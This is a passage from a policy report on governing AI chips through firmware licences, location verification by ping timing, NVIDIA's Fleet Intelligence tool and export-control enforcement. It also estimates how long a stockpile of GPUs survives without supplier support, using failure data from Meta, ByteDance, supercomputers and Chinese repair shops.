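| Petrie's firmware licence | Enforcing export controls; halting dangerous training | Signature checks, rollback protection and secure memory | About 6 months to build | Yes, if the owner installs it |
| FlexHEG | Enforcing changeable rules, especially between countries | Guarantee processor and sealed enclosure | Some version is feasible; strong physical security could take several years | Mainly by fitting extra hardware |
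| Petrie's embedded off switch | Blocking large-scale use of stolen or smuggled chips | Thousands of security blocks in each chip | Years, because it needs a new generation of chips | No |
| Baker and colleagues' verification devices | Checking compliance with an AI agreement | Traffic recorders and sensors outside the chips | Much of it still unbuilt or untested | Yes, by fitting the devices |

Ansari rates hardware off switches as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari gives remote disabling the same technical rating but considers it politically speculative, because many countries would refuse to give someone else that power.

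### Who holds the keys

Reber's main objection to a kill switch was that hackers could find and use it. A licensing scheme has no "off" command to steal. A thief who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, which would unlock smuggled chips but would not stop anyone else's. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, which NVIDIA already has to protect, would be more dangerous, because someone who stole it could sign firmware that removed the licence check or damaged the chip.

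An attacker who wanted to stop chips would try to cut off the supply of licences, by destroying the regulator's key or blocking communication with its customers. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device. These are sensible precautions against accidents and sabotage, but they don't help an owner whose licences the regulator has deliberately stopped.

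In the embedded design, manufacturers would build the regulator's public key into the chip's wiring, so nobody could replace it later. If every copy of the private key were lost, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. A leaked private key would leave the chips permanently unlocked, at least in the blocks that relied on it. Petrie would limit the damage from a leak by giving each batch of chips a different key.

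The usual answer to both theft and abuse is to divide control by having several governments sign each licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from all or a majority of a chosen group. This makes theft harder, but it can leave the buyer more exposed to a refusal. If nine governments hold keys and six must sign, a thief needs six keys, but any four governments can stop every chip by declining to sign. If all nine must sign, each one has a veto. If two signatures are enough, eight governments would have to refuse before the chips stopped, but a thief would need only two keys.

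In general, if *k* of *n* governments must sign a chip's permission to run, a thief needs *k* keys to forge it, and *n* − *k* + 1 governments must refuse to sign in order to stop the chip. Raising *k* therefore makes forgery harder but a cutoff easier. A regulator worried about dangerous AI would want a high *k*, while a buyer worried about a cutoff would want a low one, preferably with friendly governments among the signers. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed in detail a system that needs several countries' agreement to disable a chip.

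### Would buyers accept it?

Licensing appeals to the US government mainly because requiring a licence would make a stolen or smuggled chip useless within days or weeks, while a location check by itself only reports where the chip is. A smuggler would have to keep deceiving the regulator to get renewals. If an inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing those chips and keep licensing the rest.

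Advocates also argue from arms control. In an interview carried by CNAS in January 2024, Tim Fist, then a researcher there, compared chip controls to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. The comparison supports monitoring more than an off switch, because a seismometer can expose a forbidden test but cannot prevent one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty that would introduce on-chip features only in its third phase, after a chip registry and random audits.

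Buyers might get easier access to chips in return for accepting security features. CNAS suggested that, if manufacturers added certain features, the Commerce Department relax its presumption against export licences for lower-risk customers in China or promise not to extend export controls to new countries. In December 2024 it proposed exempting chips with those features from new restrictions. A company that cannot buy advanced chips at all would be better off with chips that need a licence to run, but one that can already buy unrestricted chips would lose the ability to run them without permission.

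A later administration could also withdraw the promised exemption, but the licence check would remain in the chip. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in the technology before they rolled back existing controls. They think licensing is more likely to keep controls from spreading to countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. Current chips are vulnerable to state attackers, which supports this view, so licensing would probably do less to open up sales in China than in other markets.

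A buyer would also have to trust that the licensing circuit did only what its designers said. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. But *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering between design and manufacture. The Chinese government already suspects that the H20 contains a hidden switch, so an official one is unlikely to reassure it, and Chinese buyers can increasingly turn to Huawei.

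CNAS notes that governments need not use these mechanisms as soon as the most powerful chips contain them. That is convenient for regulators, but a cautious buyer would treat even a dormant licence check as a future cutoff risk from the day the chips arrived. Chips without the check would become more attractive, so a serious move towards mandatory licensing would give foreign buyers a new reason to stockpile older chips while they still could.

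## Location checks: how they work and where they are required

A location check tells a supplier or regulator roughly where a chip is, and the chip keeps running whatever the result. The US government wants such checks because smugglers have moved large numbers of American chips into China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Foreign owners worry more about the next step, since a government that knows where a chip is might later want the power to disable it.

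### How a reply time limits distance

A ping-based check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal can outrun light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 300*t* km there and back, so the chip is at most half that distance away:

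maximum distance = 300*t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* km

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the maximum distance falls to about 100*t* km if the signal went by ordinary cable.

Suppose that an owner declares a chip in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, in Malaysia, and that the landmark server is in Singapore, a little over 300 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The shortest possible reply from Shenzhen would take:

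- 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum
- 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 ms through fibre

| Reply time | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest if the signal went by fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal took a faster route than ordinary fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

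A chip that takes 40 ms to reply could be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Malaysia on a congested or indirect connection, or its owner could be delaying the reply. An owner can't make a reply travel faster than light, so a smuggler in Shenzhen can't make a chip look as close as Kuala Lumpur by tampering with the timing. A fast reply is therefore close to proof that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only a reason to ask questions, because an honest owner may have a poor connection.

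This holds only if the regulator uses the physical limit. Suppose internet traffic between Singapore and Shenzhen normally takes 45 ms, and the regulator accepts anything under 35 ms as Malaysian. A smuggler could lease dark fibre (spare cable without other customers' traffic) and get a reply through in not much more than 26 ms. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns of this trick. Requiring a reply within 17 ms would defeat it, but the regulator would need landmark servers close enough for honest owners to meet that limit.

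IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside a restricted country and the much harder task of finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world. One well-placed server can show that a chip is not in Shenzhen, while pinpointing a chip takes several servers and some assumptions about the routes between them. IAPS expected an accuracy of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation method. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell which side of a border a nearby data centre is on.

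### Making sure the right chip replies

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby only if that chip sent it. Recent NVIDIA data-centre chips each contain a unique secret key and can prove their identity by signing a message with it, a process called attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation does not show where a chip is, so a location check has to combine it with timing. The landmark server sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs and returns it, so a recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong number. The time the chip takes to sign adds to the measured delay, and each extra millisecond makes the chip appear up to 150 km farther away.

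A smuggler might send the real chip to Shenzhen and leave a decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur. The decoy can't produce the signature itself, and if it forwards the random number to the chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance delays the reply. But if the smuggler can copy the key from the chip to the decoy, the decoy can pass the check.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) considers key extraction a real risk. NVIDIA's protection for the keys is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks, and a well-equipped laboratory might extract the keys with ion beams or laser microscopes. Each chip has its own key, so the laboratory would have to repeat the work for every chip. This would probably deter a trader smuggling a few servers, but a government might find it worthwhile.

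Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. In their test, the parts of a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it serves as a fingerprint. They ran the test on 24 rented H200s, with two starting numbers and ten runs each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would add 29 ms of uncertainty, more than the fibre round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. The fingerprint could help expose a decoy, but the test's running time would have to be extremely consistent for it to measure distance too. Tee and Happel say they have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same over a chip's life or that nobody can simulate them.

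### The H100 tests and the cost of a larger system

Engineers have already tried the key-based method on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Regulators might therefore be able to rent some landmarks instead of building them all. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype "rudimentary". The demonstration is good evidence that an H100's existing hardware can support a timed, signed exchange, but not that the method would stop a smuggler.

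The estimated costs are small for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Spread over a million chips, the highest server estimate comes to $12.50 per chip per year. IAPS's 2024 estimate was lower, at less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years.

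CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is the most thorough assessment so far, and less enthusiastic. It concludes that a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It judges each method by four criteria:

- **Verifiability:** whether someone other than the owner can confirm the result.
- **Accuracy:** whether the result is precise enough to be useful.
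- **Security:** whether the method withstands attempts to cheat.
- **Repeatability:** whether the regulator can check the same chip again.

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. That makes the comparison between the two strong, since it doesn't depend on a single guess about the amount of smuggling. But simulations can't show how many smugglers the checks would deter, and Feldgoise calls the amount of deterrence "unknowable".

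CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets the criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. It wants a single body to be responsible for tracking where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that an independent organisation run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that ran them would be reporting on its own customers and might be reluctant to find violations.

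The report also says that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Several follow from the method itself. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can't reply until it is installed and connected, so nobody can check it in a crate or warehouse, where smugglers often divert chips. With a complete register of exported chips, a regulator could notice that a chip had never reported, but the reason might be that an honest buyer hadn't unpacked it. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify the measurements.

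### Inspections and satellite positioning

Satellite positioning is a poor alternative. GPS can locate a device to within metres, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside most data centres. IAPS also found that equipment costing about $200 could produce a false signal. A smuggler would control the chip's antenna, and so could feed it a false position.

| Method | Accuracy | How someone could cheat | What the owner must allow |
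|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | About 20 miles at best | Copy the key, take over a landmark server, or use an unusually fast line | An outside connection |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 metres | Broadcast a false signal | An antenna that can receive satellites |
| On-site inspection | Exact | Use dummy servers, false labels or false staff | Inspectors in the building |
| Live video inspection | Exact, if the video is genuine | Stage the scene or generate it with AI | Fixed cameras or a guided tour |
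| Return on request | Shows that the chip was within shipping distance | Send a replica or change the serial number | Handing the chip over |

On-site inspections are expensive, and smugglers can fool the inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. Inspectors could also verify a powered-on chip's identity using its cryptographic key, which would be much harder to fake than a sticker.

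Specialists disagree about asking owners to send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or other US office. They rate this method highly effective, but CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. CSET's caution seems right where chips are valuable enough to justify making convincing replicas, though a short deadline would still catch an owner whose chips had all gone to China.

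Returning chips poses a more basic problem for a buyer who fears a cutoff, because the US government would physically hold them for a while and could refuse to give them back. A suspicious owner would also wonder whether anyone had altered them. A ping, by contrast, gives the government information but leaves the chip where it is.

### Tracking in company data centres and in transit

Google reportedly tracks its own chips to guard against theft and other security breaches (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). This shows that a large fleet can report its location routinely. But the task is easier for Google than for a regulator tracking chips in someone else's building. Google owns the chips, the buildings and the network, so the people running the servers usually have no reason to deceive the system.

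In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in selected chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) says that the shipments included products from Dell, Super Micro, NVIDIA and AMD. Unlike pings, these trackers work while the chips are still in their boxes.

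A tracker in a shipment cannot control the chip, and a buyer who found it could remove it and run the server normally. US agents have secretly added such trackers to commercial deliveries, which gives foreign buyers a good reason to inspect what they receive. A hidden switch inside a processor is very different, because it would have to survive the buyer's search and work for years.

### What Fleet Intelligence reads and sends

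Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service for customers with many GPUs. The customer's staff install a program on their servers. It collects data on the GPUs' configuration, usage and errors, then sends it to a website that NVIDIA hosts. The main commercial purpose is maintenance, such as finding overheated servers and parts that are starting to fail.

The service combines server data with network delay to assess whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA runs the servers that measure the delay and planned to introduce the location feature on Blackwell chips first. CSET would rather avoid this arrangement, in which the seller checks its own customers.

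In its December 2025 announcement, NVIDIA said the software only reads data and cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation. It also said it intended to publish the source code of the program that runs on the customer's servers. Publication would let owners check the claim, at least for that program. They could also allow the program only to read the GPU's status and see whether it still worked.

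A later version could do more, but it would add little to the control NVIDIA's driver already has over the chip. The regular outside connection matters more, especially to an owner who had kept a cluster offline, because anyone who broke into the service might learn a lot about the cluster.

### From optional to required

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to verify the identity and location of their GPUs with Fleet Intelligence, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. NVIDIA did not give a start date. As announced, the requirement covers companies that rent out chips, so it would not apply to a bank or state laboratory that runs its own.

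In *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that NVIDIA will also send inspectors to customers' sites. The headline's description of the tracking as "hardware-level" is misleading, because Fleet Intelligence is software that the operator installs.

NVIDIA was under heavy political pressure at the time. Jensen Huang was about to appear at a Senate hearing on export controls, and the US government had recently blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean partner of NVIDIA's (Yildirim 2026, *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang’s Week From Hell*). The company may have hoped that a voluntary programme would soften whatever Congress was about to require. Within a year, an optional maintenance tool became compulsory for one group of customers, although no law had required it.

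The announcement also came eleven days after the remote-access rule from BIS (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says affected providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end the access. It also says the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared.

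NVIDIA says that it will apply the rule worldwide and presents Fleet Intelligence as part of the same effort. But a location check can't show whether a provider is complying with the rule. A chip may be in Malaysia, as its owner said, while a Chinese company trains a model on it from Shenzhen. Tech Policy Press makes this objection to location tracking in general, citing a GPU in Singapore that might serve either an American company or an intermediary with Chinese ties. To check compliance, BIS would have to know who the provider's customers were and how much computing each one bought. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing those sales, but describe such audits as a new method that export officials do not yet use.

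The February deadline is a more immediate threat to the Chinese company than any feature in the chip. If the provider cannot get a licence, it has to close the company's account, while the chip keeps working for someone else.

### What happens if a provider refuses or fails a check

NVIDIA has not published a penalty for refusing to install Fleet Intelligence, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. A provider that refused could therefore lose that status and might then find it harder to buy the next generation of chips, which would be serious for a company whose customers expect the newest hardware. Nothing in the announced programme allows NVIDIA to stop the provider's existing GPUs.

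A failed check would probably lead to questions first. The operator might have a bad network connection, or might have moved the chips legally and forgotten to update a record. If the explanation was unconvincing, BIS could send inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald stress that verification only detects violations, and that enforcing the rules requires a follow-up investigation. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but criminal arrests require an indictment and usually extradition, which some governments would refuse.

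The result of a location check could also oblige NVIDIA to stop supporting chips it would otherwise have maintained. Under current law, NVIDIA is generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless it knew that the reseller intended to divert them. It must, however, investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. A report that a Malaysian customer's chips had started replying as if from much farther away would be an obvious warning sign. Under General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations, companies may not service an item they know was exported or moved illegally.

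The most severe response short of prosecution is blacklisting, as happened to Megaspeed. It restricts a company's access to new American products but does not disable the chips the company already has. Like other owners after a cutoff, the company would go without repairs or new software from the maker.

### Whether tracking leads to disabling

Critics often treat location tracking as the beginning of remote control. The Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together in its notice about the H20. In the United States, R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act as "building an attack surface", meaning that it would give hackers more places to attack. Supporters reply that a ping needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, as Transformer points out. They are right about the ping itself, because the landmark server measures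 and records a time, and the chip only signs a number.

But some advocates of tracking expected it to go beyond locating chips. The 2024 IAPS paper said regulators might one day remotely lock down or throttle chips in restricted places, though this would first require separate control mechanisms on the chips. One example was "region locking", which would "completely disable the function of the chip" if nobody could verify its location, much as some printers reject cartridges bought in another region. A milder version would slow the connections between chips until the owner gave an explanation. Foster's 2025 plans also paired tracking with a way to stop chips.

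The technical step still missing is code that makes the chip act on the result of a location check. The landmark server could issue a short-lived permit after each satisfactory reply, and the firmware could stop the chip from working when the permit expired. This would be an operating licence that depended on a location test. A tracking system would already provide much of what the licence needed: a way to identify each chip, a network of trusted servers, a regular connection and a record of who owned what. NVIDIA would still have to write the enforcement code, and owners of existing chips could refuse to install it.

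Disabling chips would also require a much more reliable test than reporting them. Suppose that a system checks 100,000 GPUs once a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Staff would get 100 false leads a day, many of which they could clear up by looking at the network or emailing the owner. If the system shut down the flagged chips instead, it would stop 100 legitimate GPUs every day, and each one could interrupt a training job that used thousands of others. A damaged undersea cable could make a whole country's chips reply slowly at once. Honest customers would accept occasional questions about location far more readily than occasionally losing a week of work. These potential disruptions give NVIDIA and its customers a strong reason to resist moving from reporting chips to disabling them.

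Some political pressure runs in the other direction. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and a successful tracking system would send it more leads than it could investigate. Members of Congress might then ask why a chip that had failed every check for six months was still running. An automatic shutdown would look cheaper than hiring inspectors. Tracking could plausibly lead to disabling in this way, but Congress would have to choose it.

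Location-check data already gives the supplier and its government some power over chip owners. They can refuse a company's next order, withdraw its support, or penalize it, without applying these measures to a whole country. Fleet Intelligence may also show them which parts of a customer's fleet are failing. A government planning a cutoff could use that information to estimate how soon the cutoff would affect the customer.

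This leverage works only on owners who still want something from the supplier. A laboratory that already has all the chips it expects to need can remove the software and disconnect the cluster, but it will have to maintain its chips without NVIDIA's help.

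## How long a stockpile lasts without the supplier

Most ways of stopping a cluster from abroad no longer work if its owner isolates it and runs it on saved software. But the chips will still break, and the software will still become outdated. Large AI clusters are too new for anyone to have seen how one ages without its supplier, so the best evidence comes from organisations that log faults in their own fleets. Their records suggest that roughly 1% to 5% of chips fail permanently each year, which would leave most of a stockpile working after five years. Falling behind newer chips would probably be a bigger problem for the owner than breakdowns.

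### Meta's Llama 3 record

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. They were this frequent because a single failed GPU can force the whole job to restart.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
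| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

Meta's table attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its count is 148 of 419, which is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the error, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95%. Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions has the same error, and based on the counts, the share is 64%.

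Tom's Hardware used this record to estimate that about 9% of the GPUs would fail each year:

(148 + 72) × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 9%

Including the other GPU faults would raise the figure to 11%. But Meta counted interruptions, not permanent failures, and did not report how many GPUs it replaced. A GPU that recovered after a reset counted the same as one that never worked again, and a single faulty GPU could appear several times. The rate of permanent failure was therefore probably well below 9%.

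### Restart, reset or replace

When an NVIDIA GPU detects a serious fault, its driver records a numbered error code, and NVIDIA recommends a first response to each code. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s, which belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Lablup, a South Korean software company, helped run the cluster and recorded 17 failures in 55 days, ten of them with GPU error codes. For those ten, NVIDIA recommends restarting the program in two cases, resetting the GPU in six, and rebooting the server in two. None of the codes called for a new chip as the first step, though a GPU that keeps failing may eventually need replacing. Counting all 17 failures as dead chips would give an annual loss of 22%, which overstates how many chips are permanently lost.

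*Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. The other 77.3% includes resets and repairs as well as replacements, so not all of those failures needed new chips.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) provides a better count of chips that were beyond repair. It covers 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 848 Ampere GPUs produced 63,253 errors, but more than half were memory errors of one type, and a single GPU caused 99% of those. Six GPUs had memory errors that the chip could detect but not correct, and four had a fault that the chip could not fix by switching to spare memory. Staff probably replaced these GPUs. The two groups may overlap, so they include at most ten of the 848 GPUs, or about 0.5% a year.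 The rate in a busy AI cluster is probably higher, because this figure covers only memory faults and Delta's GPUs were idle about half the time.

### Is 9% too high or too low?

Meta's later experience suggests a rate below 9%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs' processors, memory and thermal parts caused 214 of the 678 interruptions, equivalent to about 3% of GPUs a year. Counting all faults in devices on the server's internal PCIe connections, which include storage drives as well as GPUs, would raise this to about 5%. Both figures include faults that a restart or reset would fix. But Meta attributes part of the improvement to aggressively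 removing misbehaving GPUs, and a stockpiler who did the same would have fewer interruptions but also fewer chips in use.

The longest record comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 (22%) had a serious memory error, a serious loss of connection to the host, or both. Either fault could lead to replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The failure rate would have been about 3.5% a year if every GPU had served for seven years, but it was somewhat higher because operators installed some late.

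*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a much higher failure rate for Titan. It reports that GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, and converts this to a rate of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, only about one GPU in eight would have survived seven years, which is hard to reconcile with 78% having neither fault. The average probably leaves out the GPUs that never failed.

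*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a worse record at IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. These rates seem to cover all hardware, so they are weak evidence about GPUs alone. The need for vendor repairs is still a good reason to expect that losing the vendor's repair service would hurt a cut-off owner.

Newer chips may also fail more often than older ones. According to *Leto*, a production study found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, perhaps because the H100 has more memory. This direct comparison is more convincing than the one in *RangeGuard* (2026), which reports that failures fell from 5,600 per billion device-hours to 90 between memory generations. *RangeGuard* counts errors in the older memory but interrupted jobs in the newer memory, and many errors never interrupt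 a job. Multiplying Delta's 0.5% by 3.2 gives 1.6% a year, still far below 9%.

Heavy use probably makes GPUs fail more often too. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compared two Meta clusters with the same design and 24,000 A100s between them. Staff swapped out GPUs about three times as often in one cluster as in the other, possibly because jobs on that cluster worked the chips harder. Overall, 3% a year is a reasonable central guess for a well-run cluster, and 9% is a pessimistic one.

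### How many chips remain

A simple formula gives the number of working chips after *t* years:

N(t) = N₀(1 − f(1 − r))^t

Here N₀ is the starting number of chips, *f* is the share that would fail permanently each year without repair, and *r* is the share of those that repairers fix. With *f* at 9% and no repair, the stock shrinks to 91% of its size each year, and 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% remains after five years. If repairers fix half the failed chips, the yearly loss falls to 4.5% and about 79% remains.

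| Yearly failure rate | Left after five years, no repair | Left after five years, half repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% |
| 3% | 86% | 93% |
| 5% | 77% | 88% |
| 9% | 62% | 79% |
| 20% | 33% | 59% |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is unrealistic. Defective chips tend to fail early, and most of Delta's worst memory faults appeared during testing. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by dealing with recurring faults. Chips that have run for some months before a cutoff are therefore past their worst early period, unlike chips still in their crates. A stockpiler should test every chip while the maker will still replace defective ones.

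The failure rate may rise again as chips wear out. Little public data exists on H100s that have run for more than three or four years, so the five-year figures are partly extrapolated.

### Spares and stripped servers

The effect of chip failures depends on whether staff can move chips between servers. In a cluster of 1,024 chips in 128 servers, with a 9% annual failure rate and no repairs, about 639 chips would still work after five years. If the failures were random and nobody moved any chips, only about three servers would still have all eight working, though the others could do smaller jobs. By taking working chips out of damaged servers, staff could fill 79 servers and use the remaining 49 for spare fans, power supplies and network cards. At a 3% annual failure rate, moving chips would raise the number of full servers from about 38 to 109.

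An owner who wanted to keep all 1,024 chips running for five years could instead buy spares. The owner would need about 461 at a 9% annual failure rate or 154 at 3%, assuming none failed in storage, and half as many if half the failed chips could be repaired.

Most operators keep a much smaller reserve. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers out of 63. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU training run with four backup servers for the 60 in use, and it had hardware problems almost every week. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover GPUs temporarily out of service. These reserves are meant to replace servers while staff repair them or wait for parts. If no parts were coming, a 5% reserve would last less than two years at a 3% annual failure rate.

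Early warnings can help staff move work off a chip before it fails. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, tested a system on ByteDance's GPUs that typically gave 17 to 36 hours' notice of the failures it caught. The system missed many other failures, and a warning doesn't stop the chip from failing.

### The Chinese repair trade

Companies in China already repair chips that NVIDIA cannot legally service there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, says that about a dozen small companies offered repairs by July 2025, mostly of H100s and A100s. One Shenzhen company fixed up to 500 AI chips a month, and a second company could handle up to 200. The first had a room for testing them that could hold 256 servers.

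The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU ($1,400 to $2,800), and the second charged about 10% of the GPU's original price. An H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. At the first company's prices, a repair would be worth attempting even if only one in ten succeeded.

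The companies run software tests, repair fans, diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. A workshop can't make a new processor, so it can only replace a failed one with a working one from another board. Memory is harder to replace on an H100 than on a gaming card, because it sits in the same package as the processor instead of in separate chips on the board. Reuters did not report how many repairs succeed, so the value of *r* is still a guess.

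Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would be equivalent to a failure rate of 20% to 50% a year, far higher than the fleet data suggest. But repairers mostly see chips that have broken, many of them after running around the clock for years, and their estimate would also include repairs for faults such as a broken fan. The stock can also shrink slowly even when many chips need repair. If 30% of chips needed repair each year and workshops saved nine out of ten, the owner would lose only 3% a year.

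The two small Shenzhen companies could together repair about 8,400 chips a year. Tavenner cites an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in China for 2024 and 2025. If that estimate is right, about 13,500 of them would fail each year at a 3% failure rate, and 40,500 at 9%. The two companies could attempt to repair about 60% of the failed chips at the lower rate, but only about 20% at the higher one.

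Smugglers can also supply replacements. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That would be very few for building a cluster, but enough to replace the chips that fail over nearly two years in a 1,024-chip cluster with a 3% annual failure rate.

NVIDIA told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is good evidence against this, since its customers had kept banned chips running for years. Their experience is the closest thing to a field test of a cutoff, but it is imperfect because they could still buy smuggled parts and probably get current drivers.

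### Parts beyond the chip

A cluster can also stop because of a cable, a storage drive or a pump. Lablup reproduces a breakdown of faults in ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors made up 38.9%, degraded PCIe links 6.6%, network cards that the server no longer recognised 5.7%, and optical cables 0.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute 41% of maintenance tickets from a smaller ByteDance cluster to hardware, 46% to software, and 13% to the building or its environment.

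Network parts seem to fail less often than GPUs. At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches had critical errors or crashed, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). A cluster with 1,024 such links would lose about seven a year, and its owner could easily store enough spare cables and optical parts to replace them.

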